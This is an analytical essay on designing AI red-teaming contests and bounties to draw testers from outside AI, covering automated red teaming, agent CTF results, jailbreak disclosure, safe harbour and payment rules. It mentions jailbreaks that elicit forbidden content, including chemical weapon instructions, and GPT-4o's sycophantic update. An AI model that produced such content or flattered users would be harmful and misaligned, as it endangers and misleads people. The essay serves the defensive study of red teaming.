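Often a prize pays for work that would have happened anyway. After the second round, a reader asked why first prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was already under way when the contest began. In another reply, a commenter defended paying for good work regardless, because entrants would otherwise have to pretend that the prize had inspired them. That argument makes more sense if the aim is to support alignment researchers than if it is to bring in new people.

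Strong winning entries may even have discouraged beginners. One reader suggested that about 30 people had tried early on and then stopped because the winning entries looked too polished to match, and said they had felt the same way. When the organisers closed the prize in 2019, one of them wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. In what seems to be a later comment by the same organiser, they concluded that beginners "need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better.

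Grants and training have an advantage over prizes for people from distant fields, who need time to learn the problem. A prize pays them only if they win, while a grant could pay an economist to spend six months reading about AI shutdown before writing anything. According to Granted AI (2026), the first round of a British-led grant programme for alignment research emphasised work that drew on economics, philosophy and the design of institutions.

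Grants are also biased, though, because funders must choose applicants before seeing the finished work and will often rely on their track records. Training needs experienced researchers as mentors, and several people in the discussion of the AI Alignment Prize thought such researchers were the field's scarcest resource. Prizes take up their time too. OpenAI's 2025 contest on Kaggle drew more than 600 submissions, according to Durner, an entrant, and relied on volunteer jurors from leading AI companies.

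Nobody has compared these approaches directly. One commenter thought that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on research projects, had been "significantly more effective" than the prize, but gave no figures. To compare them, a funder would have to follow all prize entrants and grant applicants, successful or not, and see who was still working on alignment a few years later and what they had found. Until then, I would use prizes to look for talent and reproducible AI failures, and grants to bring people from distant fields into conceptual work.

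## Does automated testing leave anything for human outsiders to find?

Automated testing probably still leaves work for outsiders, mostly deciding what to look for and recognising unfamiliar harms. In comparisons so far, software has usually matched or beaten people at causing failures that had already been named. None of these comparisons asked people from distant fields and AI testers to search the same model for failures that nobody had named.

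Most published red teaming is now automated, including 190 of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Nearly all of these automated methods start from a given set of harmful requests and vary only the attack, so they can find many new ways to cause known failures but few new failure modes. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the people who design an exercise choose the range of risks it covers rather than discover it.

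### People with and without automation

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the site. The 30 challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, such as making a model reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attacks on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

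The researchers inferred automation from behaviour, such as the number and timing of requests. They labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so a player who gave up after a few tries would normally count as a manual failure. Persistence therefore probably explains some of the gap. People who write attack scripts may also be better attackers to begin with.

The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap. If manual players had tried the same mix of challenges as the players who automated, their success rate on each challenge suggests they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate.

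Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their figures don't clearly support this. Players who used only automation solved 76.9% of the challenges they tried, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. The second group may have done worse because many of them automated only after failing by hand. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones, but Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody bothers to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes.

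This compared people who used software with people who didn't. In both groups, a person chose the challenge, after Dreadnode had chosen the failure to look for.

### Agents working alone

Agents have since competed without a person directing them. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour capture the flag event at a university, with 95 participants and 17 newly written challenges. The challenges covered ordinary computer security, not AI failures. The researchers also gave the challenges to 12 combinations of agent software and language model.

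The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in computing. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

The agent's developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints. It solved two of them, enough for first place. In one case it had kept trying to run a program that needed a display it didn't have, and a person told it to examine the code instead. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. The helper in that case also had experience with this kind of problem, so the result is better evidence for adding a specialist than an outsider.

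*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a similar weakness in ARTEMIS, an agent that looked for ways to break into computer systems. ARTEMIS missed some flaws that professional testers had found. The researchers gave it hints about four of these flaws, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each. With the hints, it found all four at least once, so it had the technical ability to find them but had not recognised where to look.

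If AI red teaming works the same way, a person could contribute by pointing to a likely problem, even without knowing how to attack a model. A midwife might suggest testing whether a chatbot's advice changes for users late in pregnancy, and an agent could then write and run hundreds of prompts. But both security studies involved people who knew the field well.

### A human crowd against GPT-4

A contest for business ideas has no set answer, so it is closer to an open search than capture the flag is. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared ideas from a human crowd with ideas that researchers produced using GPT-4. Karim Lakhani co-wrote both this paper and the InnoCentive studies.

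They ran the contest in early 2023 on Freelancer.com, asking for ways businesses could reuse resources and cut waste. Each entrant received $10, and the best entry won $1,000. The researchers discarded 185 of the 310 submissions as off-topic, incomplete or blank, leaving 125. They also had GPT-4 write 730 ideas. In half the runs, separate copies of the model answered the same prompt. In the other half, one copy produced a series of ideas and was told to make each one different from the last.

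The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States who had some interest in the subject and either work experience or a reasonable score on a short test. Each person rated 13 ideas for novelty, environmental value and financial value. The table shows average ratings from Boussioux and colleagues' 2023 working paper of the same name, which describes the experiment in detail. Value is the average of the environmental and financial ratings.

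| Source of ideas | Ideas rated | Novelty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 54 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Separate copies of GPT-4 | 90 | 3.30 | 3.51 |
| One copy of GPT-4, told to vary its ideas | 90 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

On average, GPT-4's ideas were more valuable and the crowd's were slightly more novel. The crowd's lead was clearer among the most unusual ideas, as evaluators were 7.4 percentage points less likely to give the top novelty rating to an idea from GPT-4 than to one from the crowd. Telling the model to vary its ideas nearly closed the gap in average novelty, but its ideas were still 5.9 percentage points less likely to get the top rating.

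This advantage in novelty is less certain than it appears from the paper's p-values of under 0.001. The models that produced those p-values used all 3,900 ratings and accounted for differences between evaluators and between blocks of ideas, but apparently not between individual ideas. When the researchers compared each idea's average rating instead, the p-value for novelty was 0.12. There were only 54 human ideas, so a few striking ones could have produced much of the lead.

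An idea also counted as novel if it seemed unlike existing solutions to an American with modest knowledge of the subject, even if someone had already recorded it. The crowd's lead in unusual ideas is encouraging for people who want to recruit outsiders, but it doesn't show that a crowd would find failures an AI tester had missed.

### What newer models have changed

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and AI has since found things that specialists had missed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so cryptographers had overlooked them for as long as people had used the algorithms.

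This undermines the idea that AI can only find what people already know, but it doesn't show that AI can replace every kind of tester. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how closely researchers guided the models. Checking a mathematical attack on a cipher also doesn't require asking how anyone feels, which makes it much easier than checking whether a chatbot's sympathy is harming a grieving user.

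The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next month that Fable 5.2 had reached about 82%. None of the six models in that test met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

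Hong found that in the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A red teamer with these habits would probably cover known risks thoroughly and miss some unfamiliar ones. But the score rose by 17 points from one release to the next, so it is a poor basis for predicting what models will be unable to do in a year.

Newer models also weaken one of the main arguments for recruiting people from distant fields. The crystallographer on InnoCentive solved a toxicology problem because she knew methods that the toxicologists didn't. A language model is trained on published work from both fields, so a company can get some of that benefit without finding an outsider like her. A model is less likely to supply knowledge that nobody has written down. The Korean tutor who tested a chatbot for prejudice against regional universities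 drew on what he had heard about parents in one area, which may not appear in any text.

### Similar testers and shared blind spots

An AI company can run thousands of automated testers, but if they all use the same model, they have the same training and are likely to overlook many of the same things. They are more like Thompson's copies of a house-painting algorithm than a crowd of different people.

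Boussioux and colleagues' experiment shows this on a small scale. Separate copies of GPT-4 produced ideas that were less novel than those from one copy that could see its earlier answers and had to avoid repeating them. The researchers had expected the separate copies to behave more like independent members of a crowd. Using separate copies added little variety because they all started from the same knowledge and prompt.

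Tang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their four best agents combined two types of software with two Anthropic models. Each solved three of the four forensics challenges and two of the five miscellaneous ones. If all four failed the same challenges, the second, third and fourth agents added nothing in those categories. But they may have solved different challenges, and some challenges may have been hard for everyone.

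Using models from several companies should help, but perhaps less than one would expect from the number of companies, because developers train on much of the same public text and learn from the same published attacks. Models may also miss what the people instructing them miss. If the instructions never mention religious communities, switching models may not add those communities to the tests.

Suppose automated testing finds all eight of the invented chatbot's ordinary failure modes and none of its four obscure ones. The next insider, with a 1% chance of finding each obscure mode, would add 0.04 modes on average, and an outsider, with a 5% chance, would add 0.20. The outsider would add five times as many modes as the insider, but only a third of the 0.60 they could have expected to find before any testing. If automated testing had also found two of the obscure modes, the outsider would add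 only 0.10.

Automated testing can make outsiders more valuable compared with staff while leaving them less to find. Whether they are still worth inviting depends on how many obscure failures the automated tests miss, and a company can't learn that from those tests alone.

### Who recognises the harm?

Crucible could count successes automatically because the site had a list of its own secrets. A company looking for unknown failures has no such list, so a person or a program has to decide whether each reply is harmful. Automated red teaming usually uses another language model for this. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, for example, one model wrote the attacks and another judged the results.

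If the attacker and judge models share a blind spot, the attacker may cause a harmful reply and the judge may pass it, so the results would show no failure. This is worse than missing the attack and leaving the behaviour unexamined, because a mistaken pass makes the model look safe.

Hong's findings give some reason to worry about this, because the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that misjudges the quality of research may also misjudge an answer written in its own style. The evidence is only indirect, because the Epoch tasks did not involve recognising harm.

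OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a more direct example, because some expert testers sensed a problem that the automated tests had missed.

Research on red-teaming practice generally favours keeping people involved. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that automation widens coverage but lacks the contextual understanding needed to identify real harms. It proposes automating some parts of an audit, using AI to assist people with others, and reserving the rest for people. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, so somebody still has to decide what counts as success. It also warns that careless automation could stop testers from developing their skills.

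These arguments are mostly about how testing ought to work, and better models could make them outdated. An AI judge that knows about caste can recognise caste prejudice when asked to look for it. Language models have also helped people discover failures, such as the sycophancy that Perez's team found using machine-written questions. People chose the topics of those questions, and choosing topics may remain a useful human contribution for longer than writing the questions.

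### Help for people without technical skills

AI may also make outsiders better testers. A retired teacher who wanted to enter a contest like Twitter's could now ask an AI agent to write the code.

Tang and colleagues' study gives some idea of how well this works. Of the 95 participants in the competition, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. Among those who reported little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores and 91% completed more than one challenge. Among those who reported neither, 85% completed at most one.

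The groups were very small. The first two percentages match seven and ten people out of 11, and the third matches 11 out of 13. The researchers measured "AI experience" by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so it was closer to security experience than the name suggests. About three quarters of the participants were studying computer science or cybersecurity. The study therefore shows that practice with AI can make up for some missing security knowledge among technical students. A theologian without that practice might do no better than the group with neither kind of experience.

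Results also depended on how people used the assistant. Most said before the event that they would work by trial and error, but the most common approach during it was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Participants rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggested commands. Some of the weakest teams kept resubmitting the same challenge in the hope of a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall.

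An outsider who works like this adds little to what the model could have found alone. Their knowledge helps only if they put it into the prompts. One participant with no security experience did much better by asking the assistant for explanations and using them in the next task. They finished second among the complete beginners and said afterwards that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

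In AI red teaming, that limitation might affect outsiders less. A psychiatrist knows what to ask about delusions, even if she doesn't know how to automate the questions. With an agent doing the technical work, she could test hundreds of conversations in an afternoon. AI could plausibly make distant expertise more valuable in this way, but Tang and colleagues did not test this, because their participants had to solve security problems.

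### The cost of reading what machines write

AI has made ideas and reports very cheap to produce. According to Entrepreneur, the 125 ideas from Boussioux and colleagues' crowd took 2,520 hours of work and cost $2,555. The 730 ideas from GPT-4 took 5.5 hours and cost $27.01, or less than four cents each.

Judging the 234 ideas cost about $5,500, since each of the 300 evaluators received $12 plus an average bonus of $6.43. That is roughly $24 per idea, more than the crowd's ideas cost to collect and over 600 times what GPT-4's cost to generate. A company could save money by using fewer than the 16 or 17 evaluators who rated each idea, but even paying one person to read for a minute would usually cost more than generating an idea with GPT-4.

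Bug bounties have the same problem, and the company also doesn't control how many reports arrive. Garland says Google's open-source bounty has already had this trouble. A person can now send dozens of plausible reports without checking any of them. Each one takes the sender almost no effort and might earn a reward, but the company has to investigate it.

Suppose a company spends half an hour reviewing each report. It spends two hours per real flaw if one report in four is valid, and ten hours if machine-written reports lower that rate to one in 20. Stricter automatic screening would reduce the work, but fluent machine-written reports can look like the work of an expert, and the screening might reject the reports that matter most here. A first-time reporter's clumsy account of an unfamiliar harm can look a lot like a bad machine-written report.

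A flood of reports therefore gives companies another reason to accept them only from people they already know. That restriction would probably shut out a nurse who has found one real failure, though not a security researcher with a long record. Automated tools would let the nurse test a chatbot properly, but they may also make it less likely that anyone reads her report.

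## How should a contest be designed to gain from outsiders?

Contest organisers should recruit people who know a particular harm, pay for their time, and reserve the largest rewards for failure modes that insiders have not already recorded. Nobody has compared these choices with the alternatives in an AI contest. Most of the evidence comes from science and software, so it supports some of these choices much more strongly than others.

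### What to ask for

Outsiders may take jargon as a sign that a problem belongs to someone else. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an open call for research ideas that the researchers helped a US medical school write. They defined the call by a disease and deliberately left out existing literature and established lines of research. It drew 150 proposals, 78 of them from outside the university. This was probably Harvard's diabetes contest, since the details match, and that contest's winners included a patient and a human resources representative. The researchers didn't try a second wording, so the effect of this wording is unknown.

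An AI company might ask people to "elicit policy-violating completions through multi-turn adversarial prompting". It could instead ask for a situation from their own work in which the chatbot repeatedly gives advice that would hurt someone. A housing adviser could answer the second request without help.

The call also has to define what counts as a valid flaw, and most companies' current definitions would exclude much of what outsiders notice. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. More than a third had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies accepted technical attacks such as prompt injection (71%) much more often than harmful output (45%), jailbreaks (27%) or invented facts (17%), although most of the public AI incidents in the study concerned harmful content.

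A better rule would accept any harmful behaviour that recurs across varied prompts, whether or not the entrant can suggest a fix. The entrant would describe who was using the system, what that person wanted, what went wrong and how often. The required frequency should depend on the harm. OpenAI's rule that an attack on an agent must work half the time makes sense for hijacking, but applied more widely it would exclude reports of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one distressed user in 20. The main drawback of a broad definition is that it will bring in more reports that need expert judgement.

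### Whom to invite, and how many

A contest open to everyone won't necessarily attract outsiders. Anthropic's public round attracted mostly the AI security community, while Singapore's organisers got a ranking of caste bias because they had looked for people who knew Asian languages and cultures. An organiser who wants pharmacists should recruit through a pharmacists' association and record each entrant's field at registration.

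The association could also decide who gets in. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programmes. They propose that companies let universities and nonprofits approve researchers, much as the University of Michigan does for research on Meta's social media data. But an organisation answerable for misuse will probably choose cautious people it already knows.

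Money may not be enough to attract outsiders. In NASA's contests, the most committed teams also cared about meeting experts and using the agency's facilities. A pharmacist, for example, might value professional training credit or public acknowledgement.

The best evidence on how many competitors to include comes from *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), which studied 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors gave each person less chance of winning and so less reason to work hard, but it also made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more for fairly predictable problems, while extra competitors improved the result for highly uncertain ones.

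Looking for unknown failures is highly uncertain, which favours having many entrants. Competition should also discourage people less when the organiser pays for every distinct failure mode. But each extra entrant adds reports to review, so it makes sense to admit people in waves and check after each wave whether more entrants of the same kind would help.

A simple method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next report from a group of similar people will describe a failure mode the group hasn't reported before. The organiser divides the number of modes reported exactly once by the total number of valid reports, counting repeats by the same person only once. If security researchers send 100 valid reports and four modes appear exactly once, the chance is about 4%. If pharmacists send 20 and eight modes appear exactly once, it is about 40%, and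 the organiser should probably invite more pharmacists. With only 20 reports the estimate is rough, and security researchers may already have reported some of the modes that are new to the pharmacists.

### Time, training and model access

Outsiders need time to learn the problem. Acar's *The Making of Creative Breakthroughs*, an article about the second InnoCentive survey, reports that outsiders had an advantage over insiders when both groups worked hard and searched in the way that suited them. The sample was small, but the finding is a reason to prefer several weeks of paid part-time work to a 50-minute session at a convention.

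Training could also make outsiders think like insiders. Entrants in ARC's contest studied its report on latent knowledge closely, and many then submitted similar ideas. Organizers could limit this by teaching entrants how to record and repeat a test, but showing them known attacks only after a first session on their own. Entrants could leave the programming to an engineer or an AI agent.

According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers often need a model that stays the same throughout their work, and they may not know whether the model, a separate filter or the user interface caused a refusal. A contest should therefore use a fixed version of the model and label the source of each refusal. Preparing this takes engineers' time, and the fixed version will gradually diverge from the one the public uses.

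*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* criticises public events for letting people evaluate only finished systems. Inviting some testers earlier would give developers more chance to act on the testers' findings, but it would require showing outsiders an unreleased product.

### Protecting people who report flaws

Testing a chatbot for harmful replies often breaks the company's terms of use. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and the chatbot company Inflection. One was an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

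Their 2024 proposal asks companies for two kinds of *safe harbour*, or protection for research done in good faith:

- **Legal:** the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, including under US laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protections.
- **Technical:** the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal, and restores accounts that it suspended by mistake.

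In return, researchers report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company isn't the sole judge of who acted in good faith. The promise covers only civil claims, so researchers could still be prosecuted in places where generating some kinds of image is a crime whatever the purpose.

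Their account of researchers being scared off comes from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who never started, so nobody knows how many testers the lack of protection deters. It probably deters outsiders more than security professionals, who at least know the customs of their field.

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) made a broader proposal for reporting flaws. According to the paper, people who find a flaw now tend to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Longpre and his colleagues want a standard form that makes a flaw easy to reproduce, and a system that passes the report to every developer the flaw affects.

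Companies have adopted parts of both proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the first proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated that month, lets the company alone judge whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. But it invites people to report jailbreaks by email and supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities once they have agreed the timing with the company.

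In January 2026 HackerOne launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). US states seem unlikely to fill the remaining gaps soon. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the disclosure project Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it reviewed.

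The most detailed recent account is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both authors test models themselves, which gives them a stake in better treatment of testers but also first-hand experience. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, both companies require a non-disclosure agreement and grade reports by rules that entrants can't see.

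Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks lets anyone submit a report without such an agreement and tell other affected companies, but it pays nothing. The closest thing to Longpre's 2025 proposal is FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026. It sends reports to a US centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, although AI companies can choose not to engage.

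Outsiders can find it hard to tell what a company accepts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. A contest organiser can avoid this confusion by stating entrants' protections in the rules, in plain language. The rules should authorise the testing, exempt entrants' accounts from suspension, appoint someone outside the company to settle disputes about good faith, and give a date after which people may publish. Writing these rules takes lawyers' time but requires no action from other companies or legislators.

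### What to pay for

Suppose a contest has $6,000 to divide among three people. Ana sends 18 minor jailbreaks that all produce the same forbidden content, which the company already knew about. Ben sends one new jailbreak that makes a known failure far more dangerous. Chidi, a pharmacist, sends one report of a moderately severe failure: the chatbot gives wrong doses when users describe their pills by colour. Nobody at the company had recorded this.

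The table compares four ways to share the money. Under the severity rule, a minor report earns 1 point, a moderate report 4 and a severe report 8. The combined rule counts only each person's best report of a given failure mode, then multiplies that report's points by 4 if the failure mode is new.

| Payment rule | Ana | Ben | Chidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per valid report | $5,400 | $300 | $300 |
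| Severity of each report | $3,600 | $1,600 | $800 |
| New failure modes only | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Severity and novelty combined | $240 | $1,920 | $3,840 |

If the company pays per report, contestants earn the most by repeating the same failure. The severity rule still gives Ana more than the others combined because it pays for every copy. Paying only for new failure modes solves this, but most contestants would earn nothing, and the company might never hear about Ben's dangerous jailbreak. The combined rule seems best for a company that wants to hear about both new and dangerous failures, although the multiplier of four is arbitrary.

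If a contest pays for novelty, the company has a reason to say it already knew about a reported flaw. Someone independent should therefore compare reports with a list of known flaws that the company handed over before the contest. The company has a similar conflict of interest in judging severity, because it may not want to admit that an outsider found a serious flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend publishing the grading rules and letting entrants appeal to an independent expert.

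Many bounties pay only the first person to succeed. OpenAI, for example, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five questions in its GPT-5.5 biology bounty. This rule favours people who already know how to attack models. It also discourages duplicate reports, which the organiser needs in order to estimate how many failures remain. The organiser could instead split the reward among everyone who reports the same failure mode within, say, two weeks.

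Beginners also need some income before they find anything. The small payments at DEF CON in 2024 provided this but also attracted low-effort jailbreaks. Paying a limited number of invited outsiders by the hour would avoid that problem, though the organiser would pay for many hours that produce nothing.

### Who should judge

The medical school contest was also an experiment on judges. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. Boudreau's team then measured how closely each judge's publications matched each proposal's subject.

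Judges closest to a subject gave scores about 0.9 points lower than those furthest from it (95% interval 0.2 to 1.5). Judges were assigned at random, so distance probably caused the difference. The researchers think closer experts notice more faults. Distance also affected which proposals ranked highest. Ranking the 150 proposals by their closest experts' scores moved them an average of 32 places, compared with about 50 for a random shuffle.

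Boudreau and colleagues also report that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in published research. Scores fell by about 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposals, mainly because the most novel fifth scored low.

This second result is much less certain. Nobody can assign novelty at random, and the most novel proposals may really have been worse. The analysis used 689 scores, about 14 per proposal, so it covered only around 50 proposals, and it adjusted for many characteristics. Without those adjustments, the fall was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily have been chance.

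Both patterns appeared under blind review. It is still worth using, because judges may otherwise give a machine-learning professor more benefit of the doubt than a chaplain, but it doesn't help an engineer understand the chaplain's report about grief.

AI specialists might judge such a report generously because they are far from its subject, or they might mark it down for being strange. A panel with at least one judge who knows AI and one who knows the harm should reduce both problems. The organiser should also adjust scores for how strict or lenient each judge is. In the medical school contest, differences between judges explained 19% of the variation in scores, compared with 26% for differences between proposals.

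Better still, the organiser can split the judging of each submission. A technician reruns the prompts to see whether the failure recurs, and an expert in the harm decides whether it matters. An independent person checks the company's list of known failures to see whether it is new, so nobody has to score novelty on impression.

Even a good panel needs time to read the entries. In *Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (2015), Piezunka and Dahlander studied more than 100,000 suggestions that outsiders had sent to 922 organisations. Organisations often ask for suggestions to get ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, but when they received many, they paid more attention to those close to what they already knew. A contest that attracts many entries may therefore end up overlooking the people it was most meant to reach.

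Companies already have to limit the time they spend reviewing reports. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme. This protects reviewers' time, but newcomers could wait longer for a review. A contest organiser could instead reserve some reviewing hours for each invited community, and have a person read a random sample of the reports that automatic screening rejects. If most of one group's reports are invalid, the organiser can give those hours to other groups in the next wave.

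### An experiment that would answer the question

A well-run contest can show that outsiders found something new, but it can't show that they found more than AI specialists would have in the same time. That requires an experiment with three groups:

- **Near:** AI researchers and security testers.
- **Adjacent:** linguists and psychologists who study how people use computers.
- **Distant:** pharmacists, accountants and housing advisers with no background in AI.

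Everyone would get 20 paid hours, the same instructions, the same fixed version of a chatbot and the same AI agent to run their tests. Testers from distant fields would spend ten hours on a subject they know and ten on one they don't, in random order. A pharmacist, for example, might test advice on medicines and then advice on tax. The AI specialists would get two of the same subjects, chosen at random.

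This design would test whether outsiders do better because they are distant from AI or because they know the subject in which the failure occurs. If pharmacists beat AI specialists only when testing advice on medicines, it is probably because they know how such advice can cause harm. If they also beat the specialists when testing advice on tax, which neither group knows well, distance from AI may itself be an advantage.

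Before the contest starts, the company would give an independent body a dated list of every failure mode it knows about, with example prompts. Automated testers would search the same chatbot on a fixed budget, and the failure modes they found would go on the list too. The independent body would keep the list sealed until testing ended, so that it couldn't influence the testers and the company couldn't add to it.

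An editor would then rewrite every report in the same format to hide the tester's field. Two coders would independently group the reports into failure modes. They would count a new route to the same forbidden content as a new method, not a new failure mode. A third person would compare the modes with the sealed list. The main result would be the number of new failure modes per hour in each group. The researchers could also draw random teams of ten from each group, and mixed teams from all three, to see which teams cover the most distinct modes.

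The sample size depends mainly on how rare new failure modes are. If a near tester finds *a* new modes on average in 20 hours and a distant tester finds *b*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 2*k*) ÷ (ln(*b*/*a*))²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term *k* allows for some people being much better testers than others. The table assumes *k* is 1, which means finds are quite concentrated among a few people.

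| New modes per near tester | New modes per distant tester | People per group | Hours for all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 82 | 4,920 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 255 | 15,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 523 | 31,380 |

The first row takes about as many hours as people spent on Anthropic's invited bounty. At $50 an hour, testers' pay would be about $246,000, before the cost of judging. But the third row may be more realistic. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people produced at most nine reports that earned the $500 bounty, and not all of those described new failure modes. A pilot with 20 or 30 people per group would give a rough idea of which row to plan for.

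These figures are for one comparison, between the near and distant groups. Comparing all three pairs of groups, with a correction for the extra tests, would take about a third more people. The calculation also treats testers' finds as independent, although all testers would be limited in what they could find if the chatbot had only a few unknown failures. Using several chatbots would reduce this problem.

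Researchers can't assign people to professions at random, and pharmacists who volunteer to test a chatbot may be unusually curious about AI. The researchers should at least report how many people they invited from each group and how many refused. This experiment would still provide better evidence than any contest held so far.

### When an open contest is the wrong choice

Some findings are too dangerous to seek from the public. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, offers a useful way to identify them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates behavioural flaws from security vulnerabilities, such as universal jailbreaks, that could give malicious people meaningful help. A company looking for these vulnerabilities should normally use vetted testers, or set a harmless task that tests the same safeguard, as NIST did with TV spoilers.

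An open contest is also a poor choice if checking the entries takes too much staff time. Suppose the company expects 200 reports, each taking two hours to check, and four new failure modes among them. That is 100 hours of staff time per new failure mode, plus any prizes. If its own testers still find a new one every 60 hours, their testing is a better use of staff time, unless the outsiders' discoveries are much more serious. A contest may become the better choice once insiders have found most of what they are likely to find.

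Finally, some failures are hard to find just by chatting with a model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving qualified external evaluators access to a model's internal activity, its reasoning, and versions with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators need this access to assess *systemic risks*, the code's term for the most serious, large-scale dangers. No company would give strangers that access to its most valuable model. A company can instead hire a few evaluators under strict security, or release a smaller open-weight model for the public to examine, as long as the failures it cares about also occur in that model.
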